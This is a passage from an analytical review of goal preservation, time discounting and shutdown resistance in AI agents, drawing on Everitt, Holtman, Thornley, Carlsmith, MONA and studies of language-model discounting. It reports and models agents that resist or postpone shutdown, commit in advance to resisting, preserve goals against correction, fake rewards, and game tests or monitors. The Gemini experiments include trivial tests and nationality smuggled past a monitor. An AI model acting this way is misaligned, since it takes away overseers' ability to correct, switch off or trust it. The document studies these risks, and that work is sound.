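In these cases the agent gives up all or part of a goal because its present goals favour doing so. They are exceptions to the conclusion that agents keep their goals, but they follow from the same reasoning. The new goal may outlast the reason for adopting it. Once the paperclip maker really wants to preserve ecosystems, it has no reason to change back when the threat is gone, and Omohundro's argument implies that it has a reason to keep the new goal.

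### Three ways to judge a changed goal

Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent judges the future by its present goal and can tell how changing that goal would affect what it does. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examine what happens without these assumptions. At every step in their model, an agent acts on the world and chooses the utility function or policy it will have at the next step, which may be the one it already has. They deliberately overestimate what agents can do by allowing any change at any time.

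Everitt and colleagues give the example of a generally intelligent program that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. After each move, it receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The program's utility function is the reward. But because of a bug in the interface, the program can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They describe three kinds of agent that would respond differently to discovering this.

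A hedonistic agent values each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but assumes it will keep following its current policy even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that it will act differently if its goal changes.

Suppose the program earns an average of 0.5 per move while it is trying to win and 0.1 if it stops trying. Its discount factor is γ = 0.9, so the weights on its next move and all later ones add up to 10.

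| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent assigns every later move a utility of 1 because its new utility function will do so. The ignorant agent assumes it will still try to win after typing the command, so the command seems to make no difference. The realistic agent foresees that it will stop trying to win, and it judges the resulting games by the rewards it cares about now.

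Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. A hedonistic agent gets the most value possible, by its own standard, from always giving itself a utility function that returns the maximum in every situation (Theorem 14). An ignorant agent calculates the same value whether or not it changes itself, so it may do either at any step (Theorem 15). If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions as judged by its original utility function (Theorem 16).

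The proof of Theorem 16 proceeds one step at a time. Suppose an agent that chooses optimally is considering a new policy that would act badly after some observation, as judged by the agent's original utility function. The agent gives every possible observation some chance of occurring, so the new policy has a lower expected value than its current one, and the agent rejects it. The agent's next policy must therefore be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies at the step after that.

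A realistic agent can still make harmless changes, such as running a faster version of the same program. Designers therefore don't need to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, and such a penalty could also prevent useful changes. But the theorem covers only changes to the agent. The realistic chess program might still tamper with the software that runs the board so that it reports wins that never happened, because this changes the rewards the program receives but not its utility function.

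*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes a similar argument without the mathematics. If a system aims only to maximise a utility function, and is intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter that function, it will never choose that action. Both conditions are necessary. The hedonistic chess program foresees what the command will do but doesn't hold on to its present goal. The ignorant program judges by its present goal, but it could damage itself by accident because it doesn't foresee the consequences.

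It is hard to know which kind of agent a real system would be. Everitt and colleagues warn that systems built to maximise their utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, could be hedonistic. They expect designers to build ignorant agents when they assume that a program's actions can never affect the program itself. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in their model, because a single policy can include rules for learning from experience.

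A realistic agent has a reason to resist if its designers want to correct its utility function. This is also a problem when designers want the agent to learn its values gradually. If each lesson replaces its utility function with a new one, the agent will want to stop learning, because by its present function the later functions will lead it to act wrongly. Designers might avoid this by giving the agent a fixed goal, such as doing what its designers want, and letting it find out what that involves. The agent would then learn more about its goal without the goal changing.

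All three theorems assume exponential discounting, which makes protecting a goal look simpler than it is. An agent that discounts exponentially can protect its plans by not modifying itself. If Miller and Yampolskiy's agent does the same, it will take the 16 on Tuesday, against its preferences on Monday. A realistic agent with hyperbolic preferences therefore has to modify itself to protect them. Someone who saw only that the agent had changed its own code might wrongly conclude that it was willing to give up its preferences.

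### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing those ends for good reasons). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses the term "instrumental rationality" for means-rationality. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to apply to agents with almost any final goals.

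Southan and colleagues say that an agent is means-irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. Before the agent abandons a goal, it may be doing everything the goal requires. Afterwards it no longer has the goal, so it is not required to pursue it. They conclude that abandoning a goal never makes an agent irrational in its choice of means. They do not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, and Southan has said that keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it.

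Southan and colleagues give an example, simplified here, in which Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue. The job takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish the wall. Suppose she paints all day but doesn't press the button. On the first day she has the goal and is working towards it. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal. In their view, she has not been irrational on either day.

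According to the delay objection, Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she fails to make sure that she will finish. People can be irrational now because of what will happen later. For example, if Marian poured her paint away on the first evening while still intending to finish the wall the next day, that would be irrational even though she did not need the paint until morning.

Southan and colleagues accept this for ordinary means such as paint, but make an exception when the means is the goal itself. Without paint, Marian will wake up wanting to finish the wall but unable to. If she doesn't press the button, she will wake up without that desire, so she will never fail at a goal while she has it.

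Critics reply that means-rationality depends on whether an agent takes the means she knows are necessary to her goal, not on whether she achieves it. Marian could do everything right and still fail because of a storm, or forget to buy paint and succeed because a neighbour happened to have some. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses it. By this standard she is irrational at the moment she decides, whatever she wants the next day.

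The critics seem to have the stronger argument. The exception is also hard to limit to the button. Suppose Marian has decided not to press it, but could hire someone on the first day to finish the wall. If failure counts only while she still has the goal, she has no reason to hire anyone or to keep the paint. Her goal of having a blue wall would then have no bearing on the second day, when the wall is supposed to be finished. People often act on a goal to affect a time when they will no longer have it. A parent may write a will so that their children will have money after the parent dies and no longer has any goals.

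Southan and colleagues' position has a better defence. Many philosophers think that means-rationality forbids only the combination of having an end and failing to take the means one believes necessary for it. A person can avoid this combination by taking the means or by giving up the end. If Marian gave up her goal and stopped painting at the same instant, she would never break this rule. But in the example she knows in advance that she will lose the goal unless she acts, and for the rest of the first day she has the goal while neglecting something she believes is necessary for it.

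### How a goal scores a future without it

Much of the disagreement is about how an agent scores a future in which its goal has changed. Some critics said that Southan and colleagues must mean either an agent that doesn't look ahead or one that judges the future by something other than its present goal. Southan denied assuming either. He suggested that an agent could judge the future by its present goal but consider that goal's failure irrelevant in a future where it no longer has the goal.

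Suppose that if Marian doesn't press the button, her only goal on the second day will be to sit in the garden, which she will certainly manage. Achieving a goal is worth 10 to her. The last row of the table follows Southan's suggestion, so she scores −10 for failing at a goal she still has and 0 for anything else.

| How Marian scores the second day | Presses the button | Does not press |
|---|---|---|
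| By the goal she has on the first day | 10 | 0 |
| By the goal she has on the second day | 10 | 10 |
| By whether she fails at a goal she still has | 0 | 0 |

The top row shows how a realistic agent would judge, and the middle row shows how a hedonistic agent would. In the last row Marian is indifferent, and Southan and colleagues need this for not pressing the button to be permissible. Some people think about promises this way, in that they may care a great deal about not breaking a promise without having any reason to make one.

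However, Marian is no longer indifferent once she might fail. If there is a 20% chance that rain will stop her from painting on the second day, pressing the button scores 8 in the top row, 8 in the middle row and −2 in the last row. The scores for not pressing stay the same. In both the middle and last rows, Marian should now let the goal go. An agent could want only to avoid failing at its current goals, though this would be an odd way to want a wall painted. Such an agent would drop any goal that was at all difficult, and would end up behaving much like the chess program that rewrites itself to be satisfied with everything.

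For this reason, some critics doubted that what Southan and colleagues describe is a goal in the usual sense. If someone tells their boss that their goal is to finish a report, but they would be just as happy to lose interest in it tonight, the boss might reasonably feel misled. Southan answered that a superintelligence might not care about things the way people do, and that the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to cover such systems too.

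One critic then offered a different argument for expecting goal preservation, which was that people mostly judge the future by their present values, current AI systems seem to do so to some extent, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible, but noted that it depends on assumptions about which systems people will build, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom had hoped to show that nearly any intelligent agent would tend to preserve its goals.

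Southan and colleagues are right on that point, even if their argument about Marian fails. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent is a simpler example. It plans ahead and chooses the best option by its own standard, yet it discards its goal. Gallow's agent with random desires does tend to preserve them, but it judges the future by its present desires. Whether an agent will protect its goal therefore depends on how it values the future, and can't be inferred from its skill at choosing means.

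### What an agent would pay to keep its goal

Even a realistic agent will give up its goal if it gets enough in return, and how much is enough depends on how it discounts the future. Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips a day and cares only about how many it makes. Someone offers to let it make more than 10 today, but afterwards its goal will change permanently and it will stop making them.

If the machine discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9, making 10 a day forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, so it refuses any offer below 100. With γ = 0.5, it accepts anything above 20. It would accept an offer of 11 only if γ were below 1/11, meaning it gave tomorrow less than an eleventh of the weight it gave today. Ordinary impatience therefore lowers the offer needed to make an agent give up a goal, but only an almost completely short-sighted agent will give one up for a small gain.

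A machine may also try to prevent its goal from drifting spontaneously. For example, the exponential and hyperbolic savers compared earlier give the same weight to a reward one period away and have 1,000 periods left. Each makes progress worth 1 per period, but has a 1% chance each period of permanently losing its goal, after which nothing it does counts.

| | Value with no drift | Value with a 1% risk of drift per period | Share it would give up to prevent drift |
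|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.909 | 11 | 10 | 9% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 47 | 21 | 56% |

The hyperbolic agent would give up more than half of everything it expects to achieve, because most of what it cares about lies in the distant future, when it will probably have lost its goal. An agent that seems impatient when choosing between today and tomorrow may therefore still give up a great deal to prevent slow drift.

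Present bias can also make an agent disagree with itself about whether to keep its goal. Suppose the paperclip machine has β = ½ and δ = 0.8. On Tuesday, the 10 paperclips it would make that day count in full, and all later ones together count as 20, so it will sell its goal for anything above 30. On Monday, both the offer and the paperclips it would give up are in the future, so β does not affect the comparison, and by its Monday preferences the machine should sell only for more than 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50.

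Suppose a machine knows on Monday that someone will offer it 40 for its goal on Tuesday. On Monday it wants to refuse, but on Tuesday it will want to accept. A sophisticated machine would foresee this change and try to prevent the sale, perhaps by rewriting its weights or making its goal impossible to change. A naive machine would take no precautions because it would expect to refuse. It would then sell its goal on Tuesday and have no reason to want it back.

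## When such agents would resist shutdown or correction

An agent's willingness to let people switch it off could change from day to day, just as the paperclip machine with present bias refuses to sell its goal on Monday and agrees on Tuesday. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, calls an agent corrigible if it does not resist when authorised people try to change its utility function after it has started running. At a minimum, it must let them switch it off.

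Holtman simulates an agent that runs a car factory and can make ten cars each period. A petrol car earns it a reward of 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. The agent therefore gets 20 a period before the press and 10 a period after it. It can also postpone the press by making one fewer petrol car, which reduces its reward by 2. If this delays the press by a whole period, the agent gives up 2 to gain 10. The simulated agent obeyed the button once people had pressed it, but gave up reward to postpone the press whenever it could. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the press to 2, the agent earned the same before and after the press, and it stopped trying to postpone it. When the reward was 2.5, the agent tried to bring the press forward.

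*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a more general theorem by Elliott Thornley. In its setup, an agent can raise, lower or leave unchanged the chance that people press a shutdown button. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button to what it expects if someone does will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. One condition is that the agent plans backwards from its last decision, as a sophisticated agent does, so the theorem doesn't cover naive agents. It also doesn't cover what happens when an agent's preference between the two outcomes changes as the date approaches.

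### One decision with a deadline

Suppose people plan to switch an agent off on a known date, and the agent can prevent this by acting on any earlier day. Acting costs C on the day the agent acts. Staying on brings a benefit B after the shutdown date, whichever day the agent acted. This is a version of the one-off task with an immediate cost that O'Donoghue and Rabin studied. The agent has present bias β and no other discounting.

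Without present bias, it acts if B is greater than C, and it doesn't matter which day it chooses.

A naive agent with present bias values acting today at βB − C and acting tomorrow at β(B − C), where B is the later benefit, C is the immediate cost, and β is below 1. Acting tomorrow therefore always looks better, and the agent keeps putting it off. On the last day it can no longer wait, so it acts only if βB is greater than C. With C = 10 and β = 0.7, the benefit has to exceed 14.3, compared with 10 for an agent without present bias.

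If B is 12, the naive agent keeps planning to resist, but when the last day comes it doesn't. If B is 20, it waits until the last day and then resists. It behaves the same way before the last day in both cases, so its inaction so far is poor evidence that it won't resist.

A sophisticated agent reasons back from the last day. If B is above 14.3, it knows its last self will act, so every earlier self leaves the task to that one. If B is below 14.3, none of its selves will act. The agent therefore has the same threshold as the naive agent and acts on the same day, unless it can commit in advance. On the day before the deadline, the cost and benefit of acting tomorrow are both still in the future, so β multiplies both. With B = 12, the agent values acting tomorrow at 0.7 × (12 − 10) = 1.4, and it would give up as much as that to bind its later self. If commitment is free, the threshold falls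 back to 10. An agent that can rewrite its own weights, like Miller and Yampolskiy's, could make this kind of commitment.

As with rewriting weights, a naive agent or an exponential discounter would give up nothing for this. A resolute agent that made its plan before the last day acts whenever B is above 10.

With hyperbolic discounting, the threshold rises gradually as the deadline approaches. Suppose k is 0.1 per day, C is still 10 and the benefit arrives ten days after the deadline. Ninety days before the deadline, the agent wants its later self to act if B is above 11. Ten days before, B has to be above 15, and on the day of the deadline it has to be above 20. Giving a sophisticated hyperbolic agent longer notice of its shutdown therefore gives it more reason to bind itself to resist.

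### Costs and benefits that come at other times

If acting becomes more expensive as the deadline approaches, a sophisticated agent can be more likely to resist than a naive one, even without commitment. Suppose B is 20 and the cost starts at 10 but rises by 20% a day. The naive agent keeps waiting until the cost exceeds the benefit, and then gives up. The sophisticated agent foresees that on the third day the cost will be 14.4 while the benefit will count as only 14, so it won't act that day or later. It therefore acts on the second day, at a cost of 12.

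A shutdown that could come without warning also changes the naive agent's behaviour, because waiting is no longer safe. Suppose C is 10, β is 0.7 and B is 100. Acting today is worth 70 − 10 = 60. Acting tomorrow would be worth 63, but only if nobody switches the agent off first, so the agent acts today if the daily chance of shutdown is above about 5%. If B were 20, it would wait unless that chance were above about 43%.

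Present bias can make an agent resist shutdown or correction more readily. An agent that is about to finish a task might gain B immediately by carrying on, but lose C later because people trust it less. It carries on if B is greater than βC, so with C = 10 and β = 0.7, present bias lowers the threshold for B from 10 to 7. A sophisticated agent might want a commitment device that makes it stop when told to.

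Present bias is therefore an unreliable safeguard. When an agent must give something up before it benefits, present bias multiplies the threshold for resisting by 1/β, which changes the decision only if it was already close. The agent in Holtman's factory gains five times what it gives up for each postponement, so β would have to be below 0.2 to stop it.

### A goal that may not last

An agent whose goal may change has another reason not to act. Suppose its present goal survives until the benefit arrives with probability q, and it values nothing else. It then acts on the last day only if βqB is greater than C. With C = 10, the benefit has to exceed these amounts:

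| Chance that the goal survives | No present bias | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 14.3 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 15.9 |
| 50% | 20 | 28.6 |
| 10% | 100 | 143 |

Here q is the agent's own estimate, so only drift that it foresees reduces its incentive to resist.

The agent has even less incentive to resist shutdown if a changed version of it would work against its present goal. If the changed version would do as much harm to that goal as an unchanged one would do good, the expected benefit of staying on is (2q − 1)B, where q is the probability that the agent's goal stays the same and B is the benefit if it does. At q = 75%, this is half of B. Below 50% it is negative, so the agent would prefer to be switched off.

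Unlike shutdown, correction leaves the agent running, so whether it resists depends on how much resisting would improve its goal's chance of survival. Suppose that chance is 50% if the agent resists. If the correction would certainly replace the goal, the present-biased agent resists when B is above 28.6, as in the table. If the goal would still have a 40% chance after the correction, resisting adds only 10 percentage points, and the agent resists only when B is above 143. An agent that expects to drift anyway therefore has little reason to resist a small correction.

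All this assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal, which not every planning agent does.

### Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking

The model also assumes that the agent thinks of resisting and can carry out its plan. In the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists the conditions under which an AI would "go rogue", meaning seek power in ways its developers did not intend.

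Some of the conditions concern agency. The AI must be able to make plans and choose between them, and its plans must drive its behaviour. It must consider plans that involve going rogue, and it must behave coherently enough afterwards to carry out the plan it chose. The naive agent that intends to resist when B is 12 fails this last condition. A resolute agent meets it, and so does a sophisticated agent, because a sophisticated agent adopts only plans that its later selves will follow.

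The AI must also care about outcomes in the world, and care far enough ahead to have time to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from more computing power but not have time to get it.

Finally, going rogue must look better to the AI than its best alternative. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal about $10 million from her company, with an even chance of success, and would then have to live under another name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money under those conditions, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad failure would be and how satisfied she is with her job. Suppose she values the money at 100, failure at −60 and her job at 20, and subtracts 10 for her dislike of the theft. Stealing is then worth 50 − 30 − 10 = 10, which is less than her job, so she doesn't steal. With a 70% chance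 of success, stealing would be worth 70 − 18 − 10 = 42, and she would do it.

Carlsmith thinks developers are already aiming for most of the agency and motivation conditions, because they want systems that can finish a week-long project or run a company. He is less sure about the time horizon, and sees no strong commercial case for AIs that care about an unlimited future. He also doubts somewhat that going rogue would usually be an AI's best option. An AI that could take over the world easily and in many ways would be unlikely to fail and could probably find a way it didn't object to, so even a slight preference for power might be enough to make it try. A weaker AI has more to lose by trying, so developers can work on its options as well as its motives, for instance by making success less likely or cooperation more rewarding.

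### Whether training leaves a goal to protect

An AI that wants to keep its goal through training has to estimate q. In an earlier report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith examines an AI whose goal extends beyond the episode, the period over which training rewards the results of its actions. The usual worry is that such an AI will do what training rewards so that training doesn't change its goal, then pursue that goal once it has more power. This makes sense for the AI only if the rewarded behaviour protects the goal.

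In the strongest version of the argument, the AI's goal stops changing once it behaves this way, because training then has only its skills left to improve. Carlsmith doubts that goals and skills separate so neatly. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout that time, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever led to better stacking. The altruist might try hard to stack well and still end up caring more about bricks than about other people.

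Katja Grace suggested another difficulty to Carlsmith. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples might behave equally well in training, each to serve its own goal. Nothing in training would then keep the first AI's goal on paperclips, and training could change it to staples. If the paperclip AI foresees this, it may see no point in behaving well to protect its goal. But the staple AI would reason the same way and stop behaving well too, so training would no longer favour it, and the paperclip AI's goal would be safe after all. Carlsmith doesn't resolve this circular problem. He guesses that an AI that knew it would come to want staples instead wouldn't bother behaving well to protect its goal.

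Suppose an AI that wants to make paperclips will later want to make staples instead. It would want to survive just as much after the change, but that later desire doesn't serve its current goal. An agent could therefore want to survive under each of its successive goals without ever having a reason to keep itself running past the next change. It has such a reason only if its later self would do something it values now.

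That could happen if the goal changes only a little. In *Scheming AIs*, training turns the paperclip AI into one that wants blue paperclips, which would be wasteful but would still make paperclips. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a change, and the new goal would deliver 80% of the old one's value. The expected benefit is then 0.9B, so the present-biased agent's threshold is 15.9 rather than 28.6. Successive models from the same developer might also have similar goals because it trained them in similar ways. An AI that expected this might want a later model to gain power, but it would have less reason to resist its own shutdown.

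An AI might also value its own survival, or the success of whatever goals it ends up with. Drift would then make no difference, and the threshold would return to 14.3. People work for future selves who will want somewhat different things, though presumably they wouldn't if they expected to become murderers. Carlsmith suggests that an AI could learn a similar attitude if it had to keep pursuing results while training was changing it, but he considers this speculative. Relying on this attitude also gives up the main attraction of the original argument, which was supposed to apply to almost any long-term goal.

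Whether an AI resists also depends on how far ahead its goal extends and how ambitious it is. An AI that wants gold coins over the next six months gains nothing from power it can't have for a year. An AI that wants at least one paperclip, and can make a dozen now, has little reason to risk that for a small chance of controlling much more later. But an AI might overestimate how well its goal will survive. It would then act to protect the goal even though training would change it anyway, and developers would have to deal with its behaviour in the meantime.

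### Horizons that move and horizons that don't

Developers could deliberately try to make agents like the gold-coin AI by limiting how far ahead they care. An agent with a fixed lifetime, like the one in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), keeps to its plans, but an agent with a sliding horizon, which always looks the same number of steps ahead, is time-inconsistent because it keeps starting to care about days it used to ignore.

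Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent can put off a reward forever. The agent can collect ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second, ¾ at the third and so on, but only once. If it cares about only the current step and the next, it compares ½ now with ⅔ at the next step and waits. It then compares ⅔ with ¾ and waits again, and it never collects anything. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 plans at the start to take the ¾ at the third step, and does. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead without serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

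An agent with a sliding horizon, which cares only about a fixed number of days ahead, has no incentive to resist a shutdown until it comes within that horizon. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for each day it stays on, cares only about the next 30 days and will be switched off in 100. Today it is indifferent to the shutdown, and would agree to make it unavoidable in return for a tiny reward. On the last day, resisting would gain it about 30 points, so it would resist even if doing so lost it 10. Developers who want such an agent to commit to accepting shutdown should therefore ask early. If the agent cared only about the next five days, it would never resist, because it would expect to lose more points than it gained. An agent that never cared about anything after day 100 would have no reason to resist this shutdown, though it might still resist an earlier one.

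Foresight might weaken the protection that a short horizon gives, but only if the agent also wants its later selves to get what they want. According to *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009), an investor who considers tomorrow's decisions has to look as far as tomorrow's horizon, which is a day beyond today's. Tomorrow's investor has to do the same, so the horizon stretches into the distant future. But a sophisticated agent with a 30-day horizon could predict exactly what it will do and care about in 70 days and still be indifferent to it.

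### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The shortest possible horizon is a single step, and an agent with that horizon might seem useless for anything that takes planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way round this. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest total of present and later rewards. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains it to choose the action that maximises

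r^I + r^A

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A, the approval reward, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing the action's results. The agent can then learn to take the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer thinks the step is good.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes some of an agent's incentives to control things. By their definition, an agent has an incentive to control something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state and its two present rewards. In the shutdown model, this means training does not reward the benefit B unless the overseer approves of the agent's pursuing it. The agent still has an incentive to mislead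 the overseer about the action it is taking now.

Their experiments tested a related problem, which they call multi-step reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward by following a multi-step plan that its designers would not want. In one experiment, a version of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, and its programs did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

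In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. It passed the monitor and scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as it could have without using nationality, and changing the nationality hardly affected its performance.

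The third experiment varied the horizon. An agent in a simple grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. The agent could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, it did the task as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without cheating at some horizons.

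These results support limiting the horizon, but they come from small environments built to make cheating possible, and none involved shutdown. MONA fails if the overseer bases approval on outcomes. When the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval, the agent went back to conveying nationality in its summaries. MONA also doesn't prevent bad actions that earn reward within a single step, so developers have to keep steps small enough for people to judge. It also can't rule out long-term goals that a model acquired in some other way.

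MONA makes agents less useful because it relies on the overseer's foresight. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that experts at first took for a mistake. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move, because no overseer would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm.

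People can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have thought of, which would reduce this drawback. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year and asks an AI for each next step. The AI cares only about the reward for its latest suggestion. If the person can tell good suggestions from bad ones, the AI could guide them through a plan they couldn't have made themselves, without having any long-term goal of its own. Carlsmith expects that much AI safety research could also be done in short, checkable pieces. But he doubts that developers will limit themselves to such systems, because businesses want systems that pursue long-term results directly.

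He also sees a risk in rewarding short actions for their expected long-term effects, as MONA's approval does. An agent trained this way might come to care about those effects for their own sake. It would then have a long-term goal even though it was trained to optimize only one step ahead, and the overseer might not be able to tell which goal it had learned.

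## Time preferences and goal drift measured in language models

Economists and computer scientists specified the discount functions and goals of the agents described so far, but a language model, a program trained to continue text, comes with neither. Researchers must infer its preferences from its answers to questions, or from what it does when they connect it to tools and let it act as an agent. They have studied its time preferences mostly by asking it about money, and whether it keeps pursuing a goal mostly by giving it a simulated job.

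### Money now or money later

In early 2025, researchers asked a range of language models to choose between $1,000 immediately and another sum, between $500 and $30,000, one to sixty months later. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model would value the same as $1,000 now. If that sum were $2,000, the model's discount function at that delay would be ½. They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to the results. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the hyperbola fitted closely and the exponential curve fitted badly. The hyperbola generally fitted larger models better than smaller ones, while the exponential curve fitted them worse.

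These results leave out models whose answers gave no consistent discount curve. All the questions also compared a payment now with a later one, so they did not show whether a model would change its choice as the payment dates approached. This gap matters less for models than for people, because a fixed model with no memory of earlier conversations should answer the same question in much the same way whenever it is asked. It is therefore safer to assume that a model's discount curve always starts from the present. But an agent working on a long task can see its earlier plans, and that could change how it chooses when the date arrives.

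Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025 to choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. They asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half of the repetitions. They then found the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. It ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Here are the rates for four of the models at each delay:

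| Model | One month | Six months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly the same discount rate at every delay, like an exponential discounter, while Gemini's rate keeps falling as the delay grows, as a hyperbolic discounter's would. GPT-4o's rate drops between delays of one month and six months and then levels off, which looks more like present bias than hyperbolic discounting. The trend towards hyperbolic discounting in larger models therefore doesn't seem to have continued in all the newer ones.

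Even where the rate falls, the bias is small. Fitting β-δ discounting to the one-month and one-year rates gives a β of about 0.99 for both GPT-4o and Gemini. In the earlier shutdown example, a β of 0.99 would raise the benefit the agent needs in order to resist from 10 to just 10.1. As O'Donoghue and Rabin showed, a bias this slight could still matter for a naive agent that can put off a task repeatedly.

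The high one-month rates could reflect a fixed cost of switching to the later payment, as Fish and colleagues suggest, and may not be a bias at all. GPT-4o chose to wait a month only for a little over $1 extra, whereas at its one-year rate just under 50 cents would have been enough. A fixed cost of 50 or 60 cents, however long the delay, would account for the difference. In one of its 20 answers to the same question, Gemini chose $100 now over $105 in a month. The reasons it gave were that cash is useful in emergencies, that the payer might default and that $5 was not worth the trouble of waiting.

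### How the answer changes with the question

Psychologists measure human discounting with a standard set of 27 questions about taking money now or later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, put these questions to Claude, Gemini and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They estimated k, the steepness of the hyperbolic discount curve, with delay measured in days. The estimate was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for the other three, compared with 0.013 for ordinary people in an earlier study. A reward loses half its value when its delay reaches 1/k, which is 77 days for those people, 400 days for Qwen3-4B and 625 days for the other three models. In every condition the researchers tried, including one in which the Qwen models played heroin patients, the models discounted three to eight times less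 steeply than people.

The researchers then tested the Qwen models by adjusting the later payment until a model's answer flipped, up to a limit of twenty times the immediate payment. With this method, Qwen3-4B had an average k of 0.076, about thirty times its questionnaire result and six times the human figure. Its median k was 0.018, close to the human figure, and one answer implied a k of 0.657. The same model therefore looks very patient or very impatient depending on the method used.

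Asking Qwen3-4B to write out its reasoning first made its answers stranger. On 17 of the 27 questions it had no flipping point below the limit. It chose $31 immediately over $620 in a week, after turning down $85 partly because of possible inflation. In some cases its reasoning supported the immediate payment but its answer was to wait. Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin patient, chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once, because waiting might help with impulse control.

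A sensible chooser should become more willing to wait as the extra payment grows and less willing as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly reports that most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. Prompt wording can also steer models' choices. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, compared choices under prompts that stressed either the present or the future. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 mini, both reasoning models, chose the later options when the prompt stressed the future.

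The larger models in *EconEvals* were steadier. Fish and colleagues tested six of them with 36 different names for the user. The names had no significant effect on the implied interest rate, and the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation. When the researchers told 15 of the models what interest rate the user wanted them to apply, the models made the right choice 94% to 100% of the time. So capable models seem able to ignore some irrelevant details and follow instructions about the interest rate. Newer models have since replaced all 16.

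### Choosing money that cannot arrive in time

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models can take a deadline into account. They gave 30 models 960 prompts each, offering $20,000 in six months or a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline for the payoff. If the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

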